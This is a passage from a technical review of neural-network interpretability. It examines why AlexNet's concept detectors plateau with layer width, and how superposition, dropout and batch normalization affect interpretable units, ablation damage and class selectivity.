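All three would produce a plateau in the same way, because a layer that can choose from only a limited pool of concepts soon starts to repeat them. Some rough arithmetic shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 40% of the units become detectors at any width, as in the Places205 network with 102 detectors, and that each detector takes its concept at random from a pool of $C$ equally likely ones. A layer with $D$ detectors then covers on average

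$$U = C\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{C}\right)^{D}\right)$$

different concepts. With $C = 100$, the formula gives 64 concepts for 102 detectors, which matches that network. Keeping the pool at 100 gives these figures for wider layers:

| Units in conv5 | Detectors | Expected unique detectors | Detector ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 102 | 64 | 25% |
| 768 | 306 | 95 | 12% |
| 1,024 | 408 | 98 | 10% |
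| 2,048 | 816 | 100 | 5% |

The calculated number of unique concepts rises by half between 256 and 768 units, then by only 5% up to 2,048. Real concepts are not equally common, so a measured curve would flatten more gradually. In the Places205 network, for example, six units detect grass and five detect trees, while other concepts have a single unit. The calculation still shows that the number of unique concepts can level off while new units keep becoming detectors. The reported plateau concerns only unique concepts, so the total number of detectors could keep rising, as ResNet's nine units per object suggest.

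The three explanations differ in what limits the pool.

GAP-Wide computes all its conv5 units from the 384 maps of conv4, however wide conv5 becomes. If those maps do not contain the information that distinguishes a sofa from a bed, extra units in conv5 cannot recover it. WideAll has three times as many maps in conv4 and was about one point more accurate than GAP-Wide, so the narrower early layers probably limited GAP-Wide somewhat. Widening WideAll's conv5 to 1,024 and 2,048 units would test this explanation. A higher plateau than in GAP-Wide would mean that the earlier layers had set the limit.

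The comparison of Places with ImageNet showed that the training task affects how many concepts a layer of fixed size detects. The design of the wide networks also gives a more specific reason why extra units might bring little benefit for scene recognition. The scores for the 365 scene categories are weighted sums of the unit means, so they can depend on at most 365 independent combinations of those means. At least 403 independent directions in the space of means therefore have no effect on any score in a layer with 768 units, and at least 1,683 have no effect in a layer with 2,048.

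This means the final layer does not need 2,048 separate concepts, but the extra units can still be useful. Each unit passes through a ReLU before averaging, so a sum of several units can produce a response that no single unit could.

A network that detects only 64 of Broden's 1,197 concepts can still have few left to detect, because many labels name things that are irrelevant to its task and many useful things have no label. People could describe 194 of AlexNet's 256 conv5 units in the human evaluation, but only 102 units passed the IoU test in the Places205 network on the result page. The two tests set different standards, and these may be separately trained networks, but a gap of about 90 units suggests that the IoU test misses many units that mean something to people. A wider layer might make the gap larger if its extra units respond to things more specific than Broden's labels. Human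 ratings of the unlabelled units in the 2,048-unit layer would show whether this happens.

ResNet-152 trained on Places detects 84 different objects, and it can be compared with the wide AlexNets because the task and the vocabulary are the same. If the number of objects the wide AlexNets detect levels off well below 84, the limit would have to come from AlexNet itself, not from scene recognition or Broden. If it levels off near 84, the task or the vocabulary is the more likely cause. This comparison needs object counts for the wide AlexNets, which are not printed on the published charts.

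### What superposition implies about width

A later theory gives a reason to expect wider layers to have more interpretable units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how small networks store more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout, which the network represents as a direction in activation space. If there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap.

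"Toy Models of Superposition" shows that a network can store more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. Its example uses five features of differing importance and a layer with two dimensions. When the features are often present at the same time, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and does not store the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

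The cost is interference. If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $W_i$, with each direction of length 1, the layer holds the sum $\sum_i f_i W_i$. Reading feature $j$ from this sum gives

$$f_j + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i \,(W_i \cdot W_j)$$

and every other active feature adds an error. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also appears as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours. A ReLU can filter out small errors like this. If the features are rarely present together, few errors add up, and the extra storage is worth the cost.

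In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units, so it cannot give each feature its own unit. Some units are then polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues give convolutional layers as an example of layers whose features have some reason to line up with units, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. Superposition works against this alignment. On their account, tripling the width of conv5 should let more features have their own units, so more units should pass the IoU test.

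Elhage and colleagues mostly think of features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, and they acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular. When their account is applied to width, the circularity means that if a wider layer had failed to produce cleaner units, one could always say it was still too small. Elhage and colleagues also caution that it is very unclear how far their results generalize to real networks.

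Adam Jermyn and others found in toy models that more neurons per layer led to less polysemanticity, which supports the link with width. But Victor Lecomte and others showed that polysemantic units can arise even when a layer has more units than features to represent, so a shortage of units is not the only possible cause.

Chance gives a simple illustration of how this could happen. Suppose that 100 features each settle on a unit at random at the start of training. In a layer of $N$ units, the expected number of pairs that share a unit is

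$$\frac{100 \times 99}{2N}$$

or about 19 pairs for 256 units, 6 for 768 and 2 for 2,048. Even the widest layer, with twenty times as many units as features, would on average have some overlap. Extra width reduces the overlap, but with diminishing returns.

More recent reviews still treat a limited number of units as the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe these neurons as a way for a model to fit several features into a limited number of neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list superposition among the field's core hypotheses, and the transfer of results beyond transformers, the architecture of today's language models, among its open problems.

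The plateau only partly fits the superposition theory. If conv5 of the standard AlexNet had too few units for its features, the first increase in width should help, as it seems to have done, and further increases should keep helping until the features run out. Superposition could therefore be the main limit only if AlexNet runs out of features that it can use, and that Broden has labels for, by around 768 units.

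Counting unique detectors is also an indirect test for polysemanticity, because a unit that responds to lamps and, more weakly, to dogs counts only as a lamp detector. If a wider layer moved the dog response to another unit, the first unit would become easier to interpret but keep the same label. The number of unique detectors would rise only if no other unit already detected dogs.

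## Dropout in two places in AlexNet

The wide versions of AlexNet lacked dropout, but they also differed from the standard network in other ways. Two other experiments changed only dropout. When Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet without dropout in its fully connected layers, fewer object detectors emerged in conv5. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) added dropout to conv5 itself, in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, the number of interpretable units there also fell sharply.

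### What the inventors of dropout expected

In 2012, Hinton and colleagues judged by eye that dropout gave cleaner features on handwritten digits. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) argued more fully for why it should, borrowing from a theory about sexual reproduction. In that theory, reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so a gene that works only in combination with many particular others is rarely inherited with all of them. The genes that last are therefore useful alone or with a few others. Similarly, a unit trained with dropout works with a different random selection of other units at each step. Srivastava and colleagues expected this to push each unit towards learning useful features "on its own".

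"Dropout: A Simple Way to Prevent Neural Networks from Overfitting" compares units to conspirators. Ten conspiracies of five people are more likely to cause havoc than one that needs fifty people to play their parts. If each person turns up with a probability of 90%, all five members of a small conspiracy are present 59% of the time, but all fifty members of the large one are present only 0.5% of the time.

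The 2014 argument about dropout concerns whether a unit is useful for the task, not whether it has a meaning that a person can name. A unit that responds to both lamps and staircases could be quite useful for telling scenes apart. Dropout could therefore produce more concept detectors, but the argument does not imply that it will.

### The baseline and its repeats

The baseline in the 2017 experiment is an AlexNet trained on Places205 with dropout in the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. Bau and colleagues trained it for 300,000 iterations of 256 photographs each, or about 32 passes through the 2.4 million training photographs.

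Bau and colleagues also scored conv5 at several points during training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 iterations, or slightly more than one pass through the training data. They found no sign that units change from one category of concept to another during training, such as from textures or materials to objects. A variant with many texture detectors and few object detectors is therefore not simply a network that stopped training early.

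To see how much the counts vary by chance, Bau and colleagues trained the same network three more times from new random weights. All three repeats reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of detectors and unique detectors. If a variant differs clearly from all of these networks, the change in training is probably the cause. However, the paper reports this stability only for the overall counts. The numbers of texture or object detectors could vary more from run to run, since each is only part of the total.

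### Training without dropout

The variant without dropout reached 49.2%, 0.8 points less than the repeats. Its conv5 layer had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the baseline's.

The size of the shift is uncertain because the study charts the counts without printing their values and includes only one network of this kind. The loss of object detectors is more reliable than the gain in texture detectors, because raters had accepted far more of the automatic labels on object units than on texture units. Some of the extra "texture detectors" may therefore be units that a person would describe differently.

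Bau and colleagues do not explain the shift. One possible reason is that without dropout, the fully connected layers can rely on precise combinations of many units, so they could recognise a bed from a particular mixture of fabric, stripe and edge responses. Dropout removes half of fc6 and half of fc7 at every training step, which often breaks such combinations. An fc6 unit that has to be useful without the others might do better with conv5 units that already respond to whole objects. This explanation would agree with the 2014 argument, but the experiment doesn't test it.

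### Removing one unit at a time

In the 2018 study, Zhou and colleagues also examined units by ablation, a method that does not depend on Broden. They set a unit's weights and bias to zero, so that it contributed nothing for any photograph, and then measured the network's accuracy on held-out photographs. They did this separately for each unit in the layer.

Suppose the network classifies a share $A_c$ of the photographs in class $c$ correctly, and $A_c^{(-k)}$ after the removal of unit $k$. The loss for that class is

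$$d_{k,c} = A_c - A_c^{(-k)}$$

With the same number of test photographs in each of $C$ classes, the overall loss and the largest loss for any class are

$$\text{overall drop}_k = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} d_{k,c}, \qquad \text{max class accuracy drop}_k = \max_c d_{k,c}$$

Removing a unit can reduce accuracy on some classes far more than it reduces overall accuracy. Unit 115 in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes responds to beds. When Zhou and colleagues removed it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms, equivalent to 46 and 30 of the 200 test photographs in each class. Averaged over all 365 classes, these two losses lower overall accuracy by 38/365, or about 0.1 points, which is roughly half the overall loss.

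Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. Removing a unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the conv5 units, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. The small overall drops agree with an earlier DeepMind study, which measured only overall accuracy.

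Removing any unit changes a few predictions more or less at random, and the worst of these random changes across 365 classes will look like damage to a specific class. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes, as in the Network Dissection test, and removed one rotated direction at a time. The largest class losses were smaller for these random directions than for the units, so part of the class-specific damage depends on the units themselves.

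Removing a group of units has a much larger effect. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal reduced accuracy on that class the most. Removing five units lowered class accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

Ablation and Network Dissection measure different but related things. Zhou and colleagues trained five AlexNets from different starting weights and used three of them to fit a simple classifier that predicted, from a unit's IoU scores with all the Broden concepts, which scene class removing the unit would hurt most. On the other two networks, the classifier was right for 38.7% of the units, whereas random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. A unit's overlap with Broden concepts is therefore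 related to how the network uses it, but only loosely, since a unit that detects windows or trees can contribute a little to many classes without being vital to any.

### Channel dropout on conv5

Zhou and colleagues kept dropout in fc6 and fc7 and added it to conv5. At each training step, the conv5 dropout switched off the entire activation maps of a random half of the layer's 256 channels. Removing whole maps matters because neighbouring positions in a map tend to respond to the same thing. If dropout deleted only scattered values, nearby positions would still respond to a lamp.

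The network lost about 2 points of accuracy. For every conv5 unit, the largest loss that ablation caused in any class became much smaller, which means that class-specific information was now scattered across the layer. Conv5 also had far fewer interpretable units, as measured by Network Dissection. The study shows this in a histogram without giving the totals.

| Network | Training set | Dropout acts on | Accuracy | Effect on conv5 units |
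|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 baseline | Places205 | fc6, fc7 | 50.0% | reference for the 2017 variant |
| 2017 variant | Places205 | nothing | 49.2% | more texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| 2018 baseline | Places365 | fc6, fc7 | 50.6% | reference for the 2018 variant |
| 2018 variant | Places365 | conv5, fc6, fc7 | about 2 points lower | far fewer interpretable units |

The experiment's design makes the ablation result almost inevitable. Channel dropout trains the network to work with half of conv5 missing, so removing a single unit should have little effect. The fall in the number of interpretable units is more informative, because nothing in the training procedure refers to Broden or to the shape of a unit's activation map.

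The comparison has two minor weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues report only one dropout rate for conv5, so it is unclear whether a milder rate such as 10% would also reduce the number of interpretable units. The network with channel dropout was also less accurate, so some of its missing detectors could result from poorer learning in general, and longer training might have recovered a few of them.

In conv4, the layer below, which had no dropout of its own, the largest class losses instead became bigger than in the baseline. Zhou and colleagues call this compensation but do not examine its cause. The increase could be a side effect of spreading information in conv5. If several conv5 units respond partly to beds and all rely on the same conv4 unit, removing that unit damages them all.

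### Why the two results do not conflict

Both studies measure units in conv5, but only the 2018 variant switches those units off during training.

In the 2017 baseline, dropout never removes conv5 units, so a unit that responds to lamps, for example, is present at every training step. Its activations reach all 4,096 units of fc6. Dropout then removes about half of those, but any that remain can pass on the information that there is a lamp. The network can therefore rely on a single conv5 unit for lamps.

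With channel dropout, the lamp unit is missing at half of all training steps. If no other unit responds to lamps, the rest of the network then has to recognise a living room without knowing whether there is a lamp in it. Training lowers this risk by making more units respond to lamps. If $n$ units each carry the information in full, the chance that all of them are missing is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

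which is 50% for one unit, 6% for four and 0.1% for ten.

Dropout in the fully connected layers makes the network less dependent on particular units in fc6 and fc7, but still allows single units in conv5 to represent concepts. Dropout on conv5 penalises representing concepts in single units there. The two studies' results do not contradict each other, because neither study repeated the other's change. No network in either experiment has dropout on conv5 alone, so the evidence does not show how the two kinds of dropout interact.

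### Copies and mixtures

Simple copying does not fully explain why the total number of interpretable units fell in the 2018 experiment. If ten units were all clean lamp detectors, the network would have fewer unique detectors than if some of them detected other things, but all ten would still count as interpretable.

Srivastava and colleagues had already considered whether a network might protect itself from dropout by making many copies of each unit, and they rejected this as a poor solution. Repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line for the same reason, since better codes protect more information with the same number of symbols. They concluded that units within a layer would still learn to do different things.

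*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (Marshall and Kirchner, 2024) makes the same comparison with noisy lines but reaches a conclusion less favorable to interpretability. The better codes spread each piece of information over several symbols and let each symbol carry several pieces, so a layer that used such a code would have polysemantic units.

A made-up example with two features, lamp and dog, shows why mixing features in one unit helps. Dropout removes each unit with a probability of 50%, and the rest of the network has to work out the strength of both features from the remaining units. The activation of a "lamp + dog" unit is the sum of the two strengths, so if the dog unit also remains, subtracting its activation from the mixed unit's gives the strength of the lamp.

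| Units in the layer | Number of units | Units with a single meaning | Chance of recovering both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp, dog | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| lamp, lamp, dog | 3 | 3 | 38% |
| lamp, dog, lamp + dog | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| lamp, lamp, dog, dog | 4 | 4 | 56% |
| lamp, dog, lamp + dog, lamp + 2 × dog | 4 | 2 | 69% |

With the same number of units, the mixed layers recover both features more often than the layers with plain copies. In the last of these layers, any two surviving units are enough to recover both. In the layer with two copies of each, the two surviving units may both be lamp units, which carry no information about dogs. Training with dropout may therefore favor mixed units, which are harder to label.

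Marshall and Kirchner also calculated what this protection costs. If a layer can carry an amount of information $C$ and dropout deletes a fraction $D$ of its units, a code without redundancy loses the fraction $D$ in every layer that has dropout. After $N$ such layers, the network retains

$$C(1-D)^N$$

A redundant code can retain $C(1-D)$ however many dropout layers there are. The AlexNet with channel dropout has three in a row, each with $D = 0.5$. If these layers were equally large, an unprotected code would keep 12.5% of the information and a redundant one 50%. Even with the redundant code, conv5 can carry only as much information as 128 units could without dropout, which could be one reason why the network lost accuracy.

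### How far the evidence for redundancy goes

Marshall and Kirchner trained autoencoders, networks that compress a photograph and reconstruct it, to test whether dropout produces redundant codes. The compressing part was an 18-layer ResNet. They looked at how the activations of a layer vary together across photographs, and did not label any units.

A layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, sorted from largest to smallest, give the amount of variation along a set of perpendicular directions. In many networks, they fall off roughly as a power law,

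$$\lambda_m \propto m^{\alpha}$$

where $m$ is the rank of the direction. If $\alpha$ is −1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variation of the first, and if $\alpha$ is −2, it has a hundredth. A steeper fall means that most of the variation lies in a few directions, so that the units largely repeat one another's information.

Marshall and Kirchner varied dropout between 0 and 80% and found that the eigenvalues generally fell more steeply at higher rates. In the middle and late layers, strong dropout also produced a step-like drop in the eigenvalues, which they read as a sign of an error-correcting code. These results support the claim that dropout makes a layer more redundant.

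A layer's eigenvalues cannot show that dropout makes single units harder to interpret, because two layers with identical eigenvalues can have very different numbers of interpretable units. Rotating a layer's axes leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, yet such a rotation removed 80% of the unique detectors in AlexNet's conv5. The claim that redundancy makes units polysemantic rests on the theory and on experiments like the 2018 one. That experiment fits the theory well, but Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the units that lost their labels had become mixtures, and units can also lose their labels by responding weakly to everything.

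Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) apply the redundancy idea to language models in *Polysemantic Dropout*, measuring how many neurons they can switch off before an answer changes.

### Dropout and the number of features

Redundancy uses some of a layer's capacity, so a layer with dropout may also have to represent fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues tested this in very small networks in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (December 2025).

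Bereska and colleagues used a task that doesn't involve images. Each input consists of twelve bits, in three groups of four, and a marker that selects one group. The network has to output whether the selected group contains an odd number of ones. The networks had a single hidden layer of 16 to 128 units, with 0 to 90% dropout in that layer. The researchers repeated each setting with five random seeds.

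To count features without knowing them in advance, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which they trained to rewrite the hidden activations as a combination of a few features from a longer learned list. If $p_i$ is the share of feature $i$ in the total activation of all these features, the effective number of features is

$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Four features with equal shares give $F = 4$. If one of the four has a share of 97% and the others have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. Features that the network hardly uses therefore add little to $F$.

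As dropout increased, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to 50%. The fall was sharp in narrow networks and weaker in wide ones.

Bereska and colleagues explain how dropout could make units polysemantic, as the redundancy account holds, and still reduce the number of features. A layer can have polysemantic units without superposition. The invented layer with lamp, dog and lamp + dog units is an example, since it has three units for only two features. If each feature occupies several units for protection, there is less room for others, and the network drops the least important ones.

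This explanation draws on *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that the network allocates to it. A layer with $N$ units has $N$ dimensions to divide among its features, so if dropout makes each feature need more capacity, fewer features fit. Wide layers have more capacity to spare, which would explain why they lost fewer features.

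Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so there may be a simpler explanation. A network that has partly failed to learn the task would have fewer features whether or not it stored them redundantly. Bereska and colleagues call the finding preliminary and present redundancy as a proposed explanation. They also warn that the feature counts depend on the sparse autoencoder's settings, so only comparisons under identical settings mean much.

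If their account also holds for image networks, channel dropout would lower AlexNet's detector count in two ways, by mixing concepts within units and by leaving fewer concepts to detect. The 2018 histogram can't separate these effects. Training the wide AlexNets with channel dropout would help separate them, because a conv5 layer with 768 or 2,048 units should have room both to protect concepts against dropout and to represent many of them. Such a layer should therefore lose a smaller share of its unique detectors than the standard 256-unit layer does. An equally large loss at every width would suggest that mixing matters more than lack of space.

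## Batch normalization added to the network

Channel dropout lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 2 points and removed many of its interpretable units. Batch normalization reduced the number of detectors but did not lower accuracy. Two studies from MIT and one from DeepMind are relevant here, and each measures a different property of single units.

### The 2017 variant

Bau and colleagues added batch normalization at each of the five convolutional layers of their baseline, an AlexNet trained on Places205. They describe no other change, so the network presumably kept its dropout in fc6 and fc7. The new network reached 50.5% accuracy, against 50.0% for the repeats of the baseline. After dissecting conv5, they concluded that batch normalization "seems to decrease interpretability significantly". They ran no statistical test, so "significantly" here refers to the size of the decrease.

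The size of the fall in detectors is unknown because Bau and colleagues show it in two bar charts without printed values, one for all detectors and one for unique detectors. Each bar is divided into objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, but without values for these categories, it is unclear whether the network lost detectors of every kind or mostly of one kind. If most of the lost detectors were for textures, the fall would mean less, because the automatic labels are least reliable for textures.

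The batch-normalized network must have learned different units during training, because the scoring method cannot explain the fall. After training, batch normalization only rescales and shifts each channel, so the same activations remain in a unit's top 0.5% as long as the multiplier is positive and the values stay above zero.

A more plausible objection is that the variant may have been further along in training than the baseline when Bau and colleagues dissected it, since batch normalization speeds up training. But longer training seems to change the count very little. The AlexNet on MIT's result pages, trained without batch normalization, lost only three concepts between 1.2 million and 2.4 million iterations, both far beyond the baseline's 300,000.

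### How much one network can show

Bau and colleagues describe only one batch-normalized network. The three repeats in their paper are all of the baseline, and their project page also lists a single batch-normalized AlexNet, next to four repeats of the baseline. The extended study by Zhou and colleagues gives the same accuracies and the same conclusion, so it appears to report the same network rather than a replication.

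The batch-normalized network had fewer detectors than the baseline and its three repeats, but that rank alone is weak evidence that batch normalization reduces the count. If batch normalization had no effect, the batch-normalized network would rank lowest of the five by chance one time in five. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the gap compared with the differences among the repeats, which had similar numbers of detectors.

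This still assumes that counts vary as little between batch-normalized networks as between copies of the baseline, which the repeats cannot confirm. The half-point gain in accuracy also comes from a single network, so it is safer to say that accuracy stayed about the same than that it improved.

### Removing units from a batch-normalized AlexNet

In their 2018 ablation study, Zhou and colleagues also added batch normalization to all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet, this time trained on the 365 scene classes. They report that its accuracy was similar to the baseline's but give no figure. They measured each unit's max class accuracy drop, as they had for the baseline.

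To compare whole layers, they sorted the units from the largest drop to the smallest and plotted the drops as a curve. A curve that starts high means some classes depend heavily on single units. If the curve is low and flat, no class depends much on any one unit.

The network with batch normalization had lower curves than the baseline across the convolutional layers. Unlike channel dropout, which raised the drops in conv4, batch normalization did not simply move class-specific information between layers.

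The 2018 study does not confirm that batch normalization reduces the number of detectors, because its histogram of interpretable units covers only the baseline and the network with channel dropout. Zhou and colleagues still conclude that batch normalization affects interpretability, since they take a flatter curve to mean that units are less interpretable.

Channel dropout on conv5 and rotation of a layer's axes support that assumption, since each lowered both the accuracy drops and the number of interpretable units. Within the baseline network, units with a higher IoU for some concept also tended to cause a larger max class accuracy drop, but this correlation was weaker than the one for class selectivity, a measure of how strongly a unit prefers one class. A network could therefore have smaller drops than the baseline and just as many detectors.

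### Class selectivity with and without batch normalization

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) provide evidence from a different laboratory, network and data set. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, they asked why some networks do well on new images while others only memorize their training images. They reasoned that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to harm a network that memorizes. They tested three kinds of network.

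| Network | Training data | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| two fully connected hidden layers | MNIST (handwritten digits) | none |
| 11 convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | with and without |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | with |

Morcos and colleagues tested batch normalization directly only on the CIFAR-10 network, which has 64 to 512 units per layer and 2,816 in all. They trained four copies with batch normalization and four without, a better basis for comparison than the single network of 2017.

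They first measured class selectivity. For each unit, they averaged the activation map into a single number per image, then averaged these numbers over all test images of each class. If $\mu_{max}$ is the highest of these class averages and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes, the selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and a unit with the same average activation for every class scores 0. A hypothetical unit that averages 2.0 on trucks and 0.5 on the other classes scores (2.0 − 0.5)/(2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6.

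Units were substantially less class-selective in networks with batch normalization than in networks without it, where a large fraction of units had high selectivity. Morcos and colleagues plot the two distributions but report no averages, so the exact size of the difference is not given. They note in a footnote that the networks without batch normalization also had dead units, which are never active and count as having a selectivity of 0. Dead units lower a network's average, so comparing averages would understate the difference between the active units.

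Morcos and colleagues also found that units had higher mutual information with the class in networks with batch normalization, meaning that knowing a unit's activation reduced uncertainty about the class more. Class selectivity and mutual information can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a unit is either on or off and responds equally to some of ten equally common classes.

| Classes the invented unit responds to | Class selectivity | Mutual information |
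|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.47 bits |
| 2 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |
| 5 of 10 | 0.38 | 1.00 bit |

The unit that responds to five classes is the least selective, but knowing whether it is on halves the number of possible classes, which is the most an on-off unit can do. Morcos and colleagues conclude that batch normalization encourages units that carry information about several classes.

Such a unit may or may not be easy to interpret. One that responds to both cars and trucks could detect only wheels, or it could respond to two unrelated patterns. The study has no concept labels, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

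### Removing many units at once

Morcos and colleagues measured reliance on single units by cumulative ablation. They set a network's units to zero one after another in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. Accuracy starts near 100% and ends at chance, which is 10% for ten classes. A network that relies heavily on particular units loses accuracy early.

The CIFAR-10 test used ten random orders for each copy, giving 40 curves for each version of the network. The copies with batch normalization were consistently and substantially more robust than those without, but the study again shows this only as curves.

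To measure the link between robustness and accuracy, they trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings such as learning rate and batch size. They summarized each ablation curve by the area under it, which is larger when accuracy falls later in the ablation. The rank correlation between this area and accuracy on test images was 0.914. In another set of 200 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new images were more robust than the five that did worst. Networks that rely less on single units therefore tend to be more accurate, at least on CIFAR-10. But neither experiment compared networks with and without batch normalization, so the correlation does not show that batch normalization improves accuracy by making networks more robust.

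Removing units also tests only directions that line up with units. To test other directions, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all units at once, and networks that had memorized random labels were more sensitive to it. They report no such test for batch normalization, so the batch-normalized networks may depend just as heavily on a few directions that each mix many units.

### The contrast with dropout

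Morcos and colleagues expected dropout to protect a network against missing units only up to the dropout rate used in training. Training with dropout favours storing enough copies of each piece of information to withstand that rate, but no more. One might otherwise expect dropout to have the same effect as batch normalization, since it trains a network with units missing.

As a rough estimate, if each piece of information has three copies and a random fraction $f$ of the units is missing, the network loses about $f^3$ of the pieces. A network trained with 20% dropout would lose 0.8% of them when 20% of the units are missing, 12.5% when half are missing and 51% when 80% are missing.

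To test this, they trained the MNIST networks with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, some on correct labels and others on random labels, which a network can only memorize. All the networks lost little training accuracy as long as the share of units removed was no higher than the dropout rate. Beyond that share, the networks trained on random labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on correct labels. Among the networks trained on correct labels, the dropout rate made little difference.

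This supports the claim that dropout doesn't reduce reliance on single units beyond the dropout rate used in training, but mainly for networks that memorize. The comparison with batch normalization is also indirect, because batch normalization was tested in a convolutional network for photographs and dropout in a fully connected network for digits. The dropout chart also doesn't include a network trained without dropout. A direct comparison would need the same CIFAR-10 network trained plain, with dropout and with batch normalization.

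Cumulatively ablating conv5 units in the 2018 AlexNet with channel dropout would show whether dropout also stops protecting this network once the share of ablated units exceeds the 50% dropout rate.

### Why a selective unit is not the same as a detector

The three studies agree that batch normalization makes single units less specialized in some sense, but they measure different kinds of specialization.

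| Study | Network and data | Batch-normalized networks | Measure | Effect of batch normalization | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | AlexNet, Places205 | one | units that overlap with a labelled concept | fewer detectors | 50.5% against 50.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2018 | AlexNet, Places365 | one described | largest class loss after removing one unit | smaller losses | similar, no figure given |
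| Morcos and colleagues, 2018 | 11-layer network, CIFAR-10 | four | class selectivity and cumulative ablation | lower selectivity, less reliance on units | no test accuracy given for the pair |

A unit can be a good concept detector and still have low class selectivity. For example, a hypothetical unit in a network with 365 scene classes might respond only to trees. If trees are equally common in half of the classes and absent from the rest, $\mu_{max}$ is 1 and $\mu_{-max}$ is 0.5, so the selectivity is only 0.33. Real networks have such units too. Grass and trees, the most common labels in the AlexNet on MIT's result pages, both appear in many kinds of scene.

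Conversely, a unit that responds only to photographs of one class has a selectivity of 1, but it gets no label if it responds to a detail that is not among Broden's labeled concepts.

The two measures also react differently to a shift in activations. If every activation of the invented truck unit rises by 1.0, its class averages become 3.0 and 1.5, and its selectivity falls from 0.6 to 0.33. Its strongest responses stay in the same places, so its IoU with any concept does not change. Batch normalization learns a shift for each channel, so some of the fall in class selectivity could come from units being more active in general. Such a shift can't explain the fall in detectors in 2017. It is unknown whether the CIFAR-10 networks had such a shift.

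Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity, like the number of object detectors, increases with depth. When Zhou and colleagues predicted which class a unit's removal would hurt most, they were right for 38.1% of units using class selectivity and 38.7% using IoU scores. Both measures are informative about what a unit does in the network, but a fall in one does not imply a fall in the other. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features other than classes and that their results may not extend to such features.

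*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) uses "selectivity" for both measures. It cites the DeepMind study for the claim that self-supervision, dropout and batch normalization all reduce selectivity without reducing performance. Of these three, Morcos and colleagues tested only batch normalization for its effect on class selectivity. Dropout's effect on concept detectors depends on which layers it acts on.

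### Whether the lost selectivity matters

A network can lose much of its selectivity and still do well, which would be surprising if selective units were essential. Morcos and colleagues therefore checked whether removing a more selective unit does more damage. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective units may even be harmful.

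Zhou and colleagues confirmed in AlexNet that selective units matter little for overall accuracy. But removing a more selective unit caused a larger drop in accuracy on the class most affected.

A correlation between units in a finished network can't show what would happen if training produced less selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) tested this by adding a term to the training objective that raises or lowers class selectivity. Lowering it improved the test accuracy of a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by over 2%. Even a slight increase in selectivity significantly reduced performance.

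The 2020 study also checked whether selectivity had merely shifted from single units to mixtures of units, and found that it fell in the mixtures too. An image classifier can evidently work well with little class selectivity, so it is less surprising that accuracy held when batch normalization lowered that selectivity. But the added term acts on selectivity for classes, not for parts or objects, so the experiment does not show that a network can work well without its lamp or wheel detectors.

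### Matched networks since 2017

A later dissection of matched networks, with and without batch normalization, would be the best check on the 2017 result. VGG-16 is a good candidate because VGG-16-BN adds batch normalization to the same layers. A brief literature search found no study that dissects both versions after the same training, though one may exist. The 2020 update of Network Dissection examined a single VGG-16 scene classifier, so it does not compare the two.

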